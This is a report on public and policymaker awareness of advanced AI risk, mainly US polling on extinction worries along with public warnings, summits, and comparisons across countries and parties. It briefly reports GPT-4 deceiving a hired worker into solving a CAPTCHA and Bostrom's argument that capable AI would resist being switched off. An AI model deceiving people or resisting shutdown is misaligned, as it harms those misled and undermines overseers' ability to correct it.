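# Public and policymaker awareness of the risks of advanced AI, and what it changes

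## What does it mean to be aware of AI risk, and why might it matter?

Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large harm from highly capable artificial intelligence. People who worry about it usually have in mind either loss of control or misuse. Loss of control could happen because engineers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. A system can therefore end up with aims its makers did not intend, and a sufficiently capable one might pursue those aims in ways that nobody could stop. Misuse means that someone uses a system to do harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Human extinction is the extreme case of either. In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a milder version of these concerns, accepting that the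 most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident.

Experts dispute how likely any of this is. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, cited some early evidence for concern in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons instead. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could trick a hired human worker into solving a test that websites use to keep machines out. But the institute conceded that people who worked on AI every day were divided over whether machines would soon match humans at almost any task, and that it might itself be wrong. Some people who accept the extreme risks would still give priority to harms already under way, such as disinformation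 and discrimination. A person can therefore know the subject well and think the danger is small, which is one reason to define "awareness" carefully.

### Four things that go by the name of awareness

Discussions of public opinion on AI tend to conflate four states of mind. Unprompted awareness is naming AI as a danger when the question hasn't suggested it. Prompted concern is saying, once a survey has raised the subject, that one is worried or thinks harm is likely. Salience is how much the issue matters relative to others when people vote or politicians set priorities. Policy support is being in favor of a particular measure, such as mandatory safety tests.

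A woman who drives to work over an old bridge might mention rents and the school when asked what worries her about her town. If asked whether the bridge is safe, she says she is quite worried, because she has seen the rust. She has prompted concern but no unprompted awareness. At the next council election she votes on rents, so the bridge has little salience for her. She opposes the council's plan to close it for a year of repairs, because the detour would add forty minutes to her day. Her neighbour has never thought about the bridge, but he signs a petition for yearly inspections because he loses nothing by it, so he supports a policy without awareness, concern or salience.

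The gap between prompted concern and unprompted awareness is large enough to measure. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. As the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recounts, 58% picked the economy from a list of five options, but only 35% named it when asked to answer in their own words. Of those who answered in their own words, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 8% of those who saw the list. People are also much more likely to mention a topic if they have just answered questions about it. A survey that asks "how worried are you about AI?" therefore measures only prompted concern. To measure unprompted awareness, a pollster has to ask an open question early in the survey.

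The concern people report when prompted is also hard to interpret. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and noticed that questions about concern usually leave unclear whether respondents think a harm is likely or only that it would be severe. A respondent who is "very concerned" about an AI-made pandemic may expect one, or may only think it would be terrible if it happened. These two beliefs should lead to different behaviour.

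To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to compare AI with issues such as inflation, health care and war, and for a long time few did. Dreksler and colleagues warned that measuring worry about AI on its own can lead to conclusions that are too strong. In early 2023, for instance, Britons and Americans worried more about several other global dangers when they saw them alongside AI. Most of the research they describe also did not ask much about behaviour. In a database of 189 public opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions concerned what people knew or believed about AI, and only 7% concerned what they did.

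Support for a policy depends heavily on whether the survey question mentions its drawbacks. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq, and 68% did. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Surveys on AI regulation seldom mention drawbacks, such as delayed access to useful products or a foreign rival taking the lead. When these surveys find majority support, respondents do favour regulation as the question describes it, but the results are weak evidence of what people would accept if a politician opposed the measure and pointed out its drawbacks.

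### Two routes from awareness to lower risk

Awareness of AI risk can make AI systems safer only by changing what people do. There are two main ways it might do this.

The first route is political. Public concern creates political demand, meaning that politicians expect to gain or lose votes over the issue. They respond by passing laws, which lead to restraint, with companies building or releasing more capable AI later, or more slowly, than they could. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, described the start of this process in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast on global risks. She said that policymakers deciding what to regulate want to know how much a subject is "bubbling up" among their constituents, and that companies want warning of a backlash.

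There is reason to think such a chain can hold, because political scientists have repeatedly found that policy moves with public opinion, especially on issues voters care about a lot. They disagree about whose opinion counts. In an influential 2005 study, Martin Gilens found that US policy bore almost no relation to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this result came from looking only at questions on which income groups disagreed, which produced Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in selected parts of the data misleads about the whole. If Enns is right, one common reason for thinking mass concern futile is mistaken, though politicians still may not act on concern about AI in particular.

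The political route is most likely to fail at its first step, turning concern into demand for action. Voters have one vote to cover everything from taxes to abortion, so an issue they care about only a little will rarely change how they vote. Seventy per cent of a country can be worried about AI without any politician losing a seat over it. A small group that votes on a single issue can have more effect than a large majority that votes mainly on other things.

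The later steps can fail too. Politicians may misjudge what voters want, or give more weight to donors and to fear of a foreign competitor. A legislature may pass a law too weak to delay anything, or one that developers can avoid by working elsewhere. On many issues the public also behaves like a thermostat, in that its demand for more policy is roughly the difference between how much it wants and how much it thinks it has. A modest AI law that looks like a serious one could therefore remove the demand for a better one. Nobody has shown this for AI, but the mechanism is familiar from other policy areas.

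The second route, which doesn't need majority support, is that attention brings people and money into safety work, such as looking for ways to control AI systems, testing models for dangerous abilities and drafting rules. A few hundred capable researchers may be enough to make a difference, as may one donor or a minister with a budget. This route therefore depends less on public opinion than on elite attention, meaning the time and understanding that officials, executives and leading experts give to the subject. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is an example. *Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement from one of its sessions, records that governments planned to fund public bodies able to test the most advanced models, and that Britain announced it had already set one up.

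This route tends to fail at a later step, when developers decide whether to act on what is known. A tester can find that a model would help someone build a weapon, and a researcher can invent a better way of controlling it, but the developer still chooses whether to delay the release or pay for the method. The participants in that session agreed that tests should take place before and after release, but not that anyone could stop a release because of the results. Attention can also be misdirected at the start, because the belief that AI will be immensely powerful is as much a reason to invest in building it as to make it safe.

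The two routes can complement each other. A law can require a company to act on what testers find, and legislators who want such a law need specialists to tell them what to put in it.

### Public warnings, 2014 to 2025

Well-known people tried to set both routes going long before 2026. Five of their efforts come up again and again in later debate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The title refers to AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom argued that such a machine could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and that people might not get a second chance to correct it. He wanted researchers to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one. A research field grew up around this question, but developers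 kept making more capable systems while the problem remained unsolved.

The next warning came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, when the institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which cites Bostrom's book. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable way, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind, and two eminent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, although pranksters had added some false names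 in the first days.

No pause followed. Fortune (2023) had immediately pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute replied that a limit could apply to the computation used in training, which is a fair proxy for a model's power. It added that the laboratories might themselves welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. By November the British government was preparing to test the next generation of models, some of which were due for release in 2024.

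On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, declared in a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notably lists people building the technology among the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not.

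None of those three chief executives had signed the pause letter. The new statement was easier to sign because it committed nobody to anything, and signatories could keep training larger models. Its organisers had the more limited aim of opening up discussion, because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). They largely succeeded, and heads of government were discussing loss of control five months later. But the money and law devoted to extinction risk in the following two years do not suggest that it became a global priority on a level with nuclear war.

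That discussion took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. Countries including the United States, China, Brazil and Rwanda joined the declaration. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies suited to their own circumstances and to meet again. On the second day a smaller group, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing. It consisted of ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

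Much of what the participants promised happened. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers reported that seven companies had published safety policies, that Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute and that Bengio would chair an international report on the science. Further summits met in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and Bengio's panel published its full report in January 2025. But the promises were modest. The declaration placed no legal duties on developers, and the participating countries did not ask anyone to slow down. The Bletchley summit is good evidence for the second route, in which attention produces staff and institutions, but it provides very little evidence for the first.

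The last of the five warnings went furthest. On 22 October 2025 the institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives public opinion a formal role, which none of the earlier appeals did. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell among the signatories, along with the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The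 three chief executives who had signed in May 2023 did not sign this statement.

Russell described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose developers thought it might cause extinction, rather than a ban in the usual sense. The number of supporters is uncertain. The statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while another page on the institute's site lists 134,015. Both figures are far higher than the pause letter's. No government had adopted the prohibition by the end of 2025, and the leading companies continued to work towards superintelligence.

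## How many people see AI as a danger to humanity?

In American surveys, the answer depends heavily on what pollsters ask. YouGov (2025), polling for Yahoo in the week after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, found that 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Seven months later, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Public opinion is unlikely to have swung this much within a year, so the differences between the questions probably explain most of the spread.

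### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of threats to human survival, uses a question that doesn't mention AI. It asks American adults to list three events they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", with the most probable first. Anyone who lists AI counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

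In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 7% of participants named AI. The figure was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. These figures are close to a measure of unprompted awareness, though the question raises the subject of extinction. They don't measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone almost certain that humanity will survive the century can still list nuclear war, a pandemic and AI, because participants are asked for three answers whatever they believe.

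Only about 300 people took part in each survey, so chance alone could move the figures by several points. If researchers pick *n* people at random and a share *p* give a certain answer, the standard error (roughly the typical gap between the sample's figure and the true one) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the August 2026 survey that is √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or about 2.7 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the margin of error is ±5.4 points, and the true figure plausibly lies between 29% and 39%.

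The 10-point rise is very unlikely to be due to sampling error alone, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 3 to 17 points. The December 2025 figure of 24% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Combined with the other survey's 2.7 points, this gives a standard error for the difference of √(2.7² + 2.5²), or about 3.7 points. The rise is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one pair of surveys in 150.

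By the same arithmetic, the evidence for other changes in the series is weaker. The rise from 12% to 15% is only about one standard error and could easily be noise. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness has been rising faster in 2026 than in the two years before. Its figures put the increase at roughly half a percentage point a month before 2026 and one and a quarter since, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

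All of this assumes a random sample, which the Observatory doesn't have. It recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the more expensive alternative, a probability-based panel. Its recruiters start from randomly selected households, each with a known chance of selection, and approach them by post, email, telephone and in person. The formula describes the gap between the survey and the country only for a sample of that kind. A sample of volunteers has an additional error of unknown size, because people who join a survey website may differ from the rest of the population in ways that affect their answers. For instance, they probably spend more time online and may see more discussion of AI.

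Pollsters can correct some of this by weighting, which gives more influence to answers from groups underrepresented in the sample. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, did something similar with 2,407 Prolific participants. It modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used the model to predict the answers of the whole adult population. Neither method can correct for traits it leaves out, such as an interest in technology.

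Weighting also increases the random error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a probability-based survey of 1,320 adults, which would have a margin of ±2.7 points if it were a simple random sample. Annenberg puts the design effect, the factor by which the survey's design and weighting increase the variance, at 1.67. The margin grows by the square root of that, to about ±3.5 points. The Observatory doesn't mention any weighting. With the same design effect, its latest rise would be 2.1 standard errors instead of 2.7.

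A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend. If Prolific users always named AI eight points more often than other people, the true level in August 2026 would be 26%, but the rise would still be 10 points. The trend would be misleading if the mix of Prolific users had changed, or if they reacted more strongly than others to the same news. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take its questions seriously and that the 34% is not very meaningful on its own. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey, still concluded that awareness was "robustly rising among the general public", but a sample of 300 volunteers can't establish that.

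Some evidence points against a steady rise. In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 adults a list of 11 possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three as the most likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 16% chose robots or AI, well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The share for AI was about the same in 2023, at 17%. It should have grown if awareness had been rising steadily among the general public. Most of the rise may have come after August 2025, or Prolific users may have changed more than other people did. YouGov could help settle this by repeating its question.

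### Why prompted answers run from 27% to 73%

A poll that the London firm Public First ran for POLITICO in September 2026 falls between the extremes. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% of adults said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the same answers using "chance" instead of "risk", and adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline overstates the result, since people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

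| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (paraphrase) | 27% likely |
| YouGov for Yahoo | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that the prediction "AI will destroy humanity" will come true "at some point in the future" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
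| Public First for POLITICO, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity (paraphrase) | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 would tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. The same person could reasonably call that a moderate risk in the POLITICO poll, and would tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned. Holding the same belief throughout, they would be left out of the 27% but counted in both the 63% and the 73%.

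In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and estimated that the median answer among US adults was 15%. Some very high answers raised the mean to 26%, but the most common answer was only about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. Two months earlier, the same organisation had offered a scale of words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of adults considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". General worry about AI hardly changed between the two surveys, so the difference probably comes mostly from the answer format. Presumably some people who thought the risk was negligible wrote 5% or 10% when they had to give a number.

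The wording of the danger also matters. Quinnipiac's question has two hedges, "could" and "potentially", so people can agree with it while thinking that AI almost certainly won't threaten human survival. Similar questions drew high figures long before the events of 2026. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a Miami radio station's report on a YouGov survey of registered voters, records that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The 73% figure from September 2026 is therefore weak evidence that fear has grown.

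A longer time horizon should also raise the numbers, because a small yearly risk adds up. If AI had a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance would be about 5% over ten years, 39% over a century and 63% over two centuries. The Observatory sets a limit of 100 years, but YouGov's question for Yahoo has none, so a person could call the destruction of humanity likely while expecting it in 2500. Few people will do this calculation during a survey, but some will notice that "at some point in the future" covers a long time.

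None of this explains why twice as many people called the outcome likely in the Yahoo survey as in The Argument's. Both asked about likelihood, and The Argument's summary doesn't mention a time limit either. The wording may be part of the reason, since "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct" and could describe a ruined civilisation with survivors. The Yahoo question also had no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to pick a side.

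Agreement bias, the tendency to accept whatever statement a pollster offers, probably played a part too. A majority of respondents called each of the survey's five predictions about AI likely. 61% said AI was likely never to surpass human intelligence, and 63% said it was likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have accepted both predictions, which are very hard to reconcile. The destruction of humanity drew the least agreement, at 53%. Some of those people surely meant it, but others were just agreeing with what they were offered, and there is no way to tell from the survey how many.

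People also call more dangers likely when they can judge each one separately. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about each of several possible causes of human extinction, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 25% said the same of an alien invasion. When people could choose at most three causes from the August 2025 list, only 16% chose AI and 2% chose aliens. The alien invasion is a useful comparison because it shows how many people will call a remote possibility "somewhat likely" when they don't have to choose between causes.

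Differences between the samples matter much less. The Argument polled registered voters, while the other three pollsters included adults who can't or don't vote. In the POLITICO poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so about 65% of them combined did, close to the 63% for all adults.

The effect of timing is harder to assess. The POLITICO and Quinnipiac figures both come from September 2026, when AI had just become prominent in the news as a threat to human life. Landymore recounts that a researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and that Dario Amodei had called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman. These warnings may well have raised the figures, but the September polls also asked looser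 questions than The Argument had in June, so it's impossible to tell from these polls how many points the news added. Timing can't explain the gap between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27%, because the higher figure came first.

The share of people giving the firmest answers varies less from poll to poll. In the Yahoo survey, 20% thought it *very* likely that AI would destroy humanity, and in the POLITICO poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI could. It seems safe to say that about a fifth of American adults will say they strongly expect catastrophe when a pollster asks. A much larger group, perhaps half the country, takes the possibility seriously enough to agree with a mild statement of it, and more people agree when the statement is milder.

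### Changes over time

YouGov has tracked concern over time by repeatedly asking how concerned people are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported that the figure was 36% among 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then recorded an increase between March and June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) gives 45% for around the start of April 2026, with 18% very concerned and another 18% not sure. Concern was therefore almost the same as in 2023, after three years of rapid progress in AI and public warnings about it.

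The share of people who see AI as a danger to humanity may have risen since. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry increased greatly among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, also points to a recent change. But the only trend that Quinnipiac University reported alongside its 73% was on whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and it was flat. 53% said harm and 34% said good, about the same as in March. Perhaps the September warnings changed what people expected for humanity but not what they expected for themselves.

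Responses to a slightly different YouGov question from March 2026 suggest that people hold these opinions loosely. When YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI a few weeks later. The gap is small enough to be sampling error, but it could also arise because naming AI reminds people of a danger they would otherwise overlook.

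The longest regular survey series measures general unease and doesn't mention extinction. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the following figures.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
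|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. The national figure has since stayed within two points of its 2023 level, although *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern has kept rising. Pew ran its latest survey in June 2026, before the September warnings. The other surveys from the first half of the year also suggest that opinion was negative but fairly settled. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement in March. Annenberg found in June and July that 39% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years and 18% expected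 a positive one. The spring figures were 42% and 17%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Most of Annenberg's respondents took part in both surveys, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another. Many people had therefore changed their answers within four months, but the changes mostly cancelled out, leaving the total stable. One would expect this if people had a general feeling about AI and worked out a specific answer each time someone asked.

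It may also explain how the Observatory's figure could more than double after April 2024 while Pew's stayed flat. Someone who was uneasy about AI in 2023 because of deepfakes or their job could be just as uneasy in 2026 but now also think of extinction, which would raise the Observatory's figure but not Pew's. Alternatively, the views of Prolific users may have diverged from those of the rest of the population. Asking a probability-based panel the Observatory's question could test this.

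### Misuse or loss of control

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University also asked Americans which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI came first by 52% to 33%, with 12% giving no opinion and 2% volunteering that there would be no harm. Misuse ranked ahead of loss of control even though the poll came just after warnings that were largely about losing control of AI systems. Misuse is perhaps easier to picture, since everyone knows of people who have used a new technology to hurt others.

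People had to choose between answers, so the result doesn't show that only a third are worried about AI acting alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In the Yahoo survey a year earlier, 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, ten points more than thought it would destroy humanity. So at least some people expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive.

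Extinction is also far from people's strongest worry about AI. In a spring 2026 YouGov poll, 18% of adults were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deceptive video and audio, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 45% about AI replacing jobs and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons.

People who accept that the risk is serious do not necessarily spend much time worrying about it. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published days earlier. In the same survey, an estimated 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives.

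## How do views differ between countries, parties and AI researchers?

Most of the polls described so far come from the United States, which is more anxious about AI than most countries. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, an average of 51% of people said products and services that use AI made them excited and 50% said they made them nervous, with many feeling both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. English-speaking countries are particularly wary. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain, and adds that Americans were the most likely of all to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. In Britain, 62% were nervous and only 29% were excited, eight points fewer than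 in 2025, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

The Ipsos results are not good evidence of how people see the risks of advanced AI, because the survey asked about products and services. Someone in Indonesia who is excited about a translation app can still fear that AI will escape human control, while the only thing making someone in Britain nervous might be that their bank has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot.

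### Severe risk outside the United States

In China, it is hard to infer from general attitudes to AI whether people fear it. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans. The essay argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether this enthusiasm reflects hope or fear, because of memories of the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who hurries to learn AI tools may love them or be terrified of losing her job. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The government does discuss extreme risks, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures to "forestall loss of control". But polls asking the Chinese public about extinction are hard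 to find.

The most informative international comparison comes from an experiment that required people to make trade-offs. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers used people's choices between the proposals to estimate how much each feature mattered.

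Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Since each choice was between two proposals, this implies a split of about 56% to 44%. This moderate preference was about four times as large as the preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.072).

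Chinese respondents were nevertheless among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation. They seem to want rules, but not necessarily ones that put safety ahead of innovation. They also preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI at work, in policing and in warfare, so their results don't show how people would weigh innovation against a risk of extinction. People who saw AI as riskier put more weight on safety, which suggests that the preference for safety would be stronger if people took extinction seriously.

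Britain has better data on extinction itself. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked people there to name, without prompting, the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Its report, *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), estimates that 9% of adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans a similar question that April, 15% named AI. Britons may have been less aware of the danger, but much of the gap could come from the difference in method, since the American figure came from about 300 volunteers and the British one from a model of the whole adult population.

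When Britons choose up to three causes from a list, the trend resembles the American one. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 and that the share rose by 10 points in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the first public warnings.

Many Britons also expect severe harm well short of extinction. In a 2026 study by King's College London, 57% thought AI would lead to widespread unemployment, and 22% thought it would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. A government might reasonably treat civil unrest as an emergency, but the signatories of the 2023 statement were warning about extinction. Most other countries have been studied little. Dreksler and colleagues found the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in research on public attitudes to AI, and warned against applying North American and European results elsewhere.

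### Party and age in the United States

Tech Brew (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The gap had vanished by June 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Tech Brew called this a rare consensus.

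It may instead have been the point where two trends crossed, because in 2026 Democrats were clearly the more worried party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March they were more likely to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a similar gap on the pace of development from an AP-NORC poll in September. YouGov found another gap that month on how serious the risks were.

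| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| AI is developing too quickly in the US | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
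| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The four questions differ, so the table can't prove that the parties have moved apart, but repeated measurements also suggest that they have. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and Axios (2026) reports that the gap has since widened to 12 points. Worry about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives. Axios notes that the White House changed hands in this period. Republicans may have come to see the industry more favourably, and Democrats less favourably, because a Republican president supports it.

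The parties disagree more about how worried to be than about whether AI needs controlling. Most Republicans think AI is developing too quickly and want more regulation. Labow adds that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, as do eight in ten adults overall.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center emphasises that AI divides Americans less than other issues do. It asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but it is still very large. The question also names two presidential candidates, so it mostly measures what people think of them. A more informative result is that 24% expected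 Harris and Trump to do about the same on AI, more than on any other issue. Many people evidently didn't yet know how the two sides differed on AI.

Public opinion on AI may divide along party lines once the parties take opposing positions. Most people have little time to study AI policy, so it is reasonable for them to adopt the views of politicians they already trust. This happened with climate change. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed in 2008 that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely in the late 1990s to say that global warming had begun, but were more than 30 percentage points apart a decade later. The scientific evidence had grown stronger over that period, which shows that better evidence doesn't guarantee agreement.

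Lundgren and Tallberg found that in the seven countries they studied, being on the left or the right made no difference to whether people wanted AI regulated or what kind of regulation they preferred. AI policy therefore doesn't seem to divide people by ideology the way taxation does, and any lasting split would have to come from the parties.

By autumn 2026, neither American party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage in trust to handle AI. A few weeks later, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported a small advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A politician who took up AI safety now could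 win over some of that 39%, but would also risk turning the other party's voters against AI safety.

Views now also differ by age, and young people have become more negative about AI even though they use it the most. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The share who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% over the past year.

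Among all adults, 39% said AI does more harm than good, almost the same as the 40% in 2023. But the share among adults under 30 has risen by 17 points since then, taking them from the least negative age group to the most. Because they make up about a fifth of adults, the share among everyone older must have fallen by about five points.

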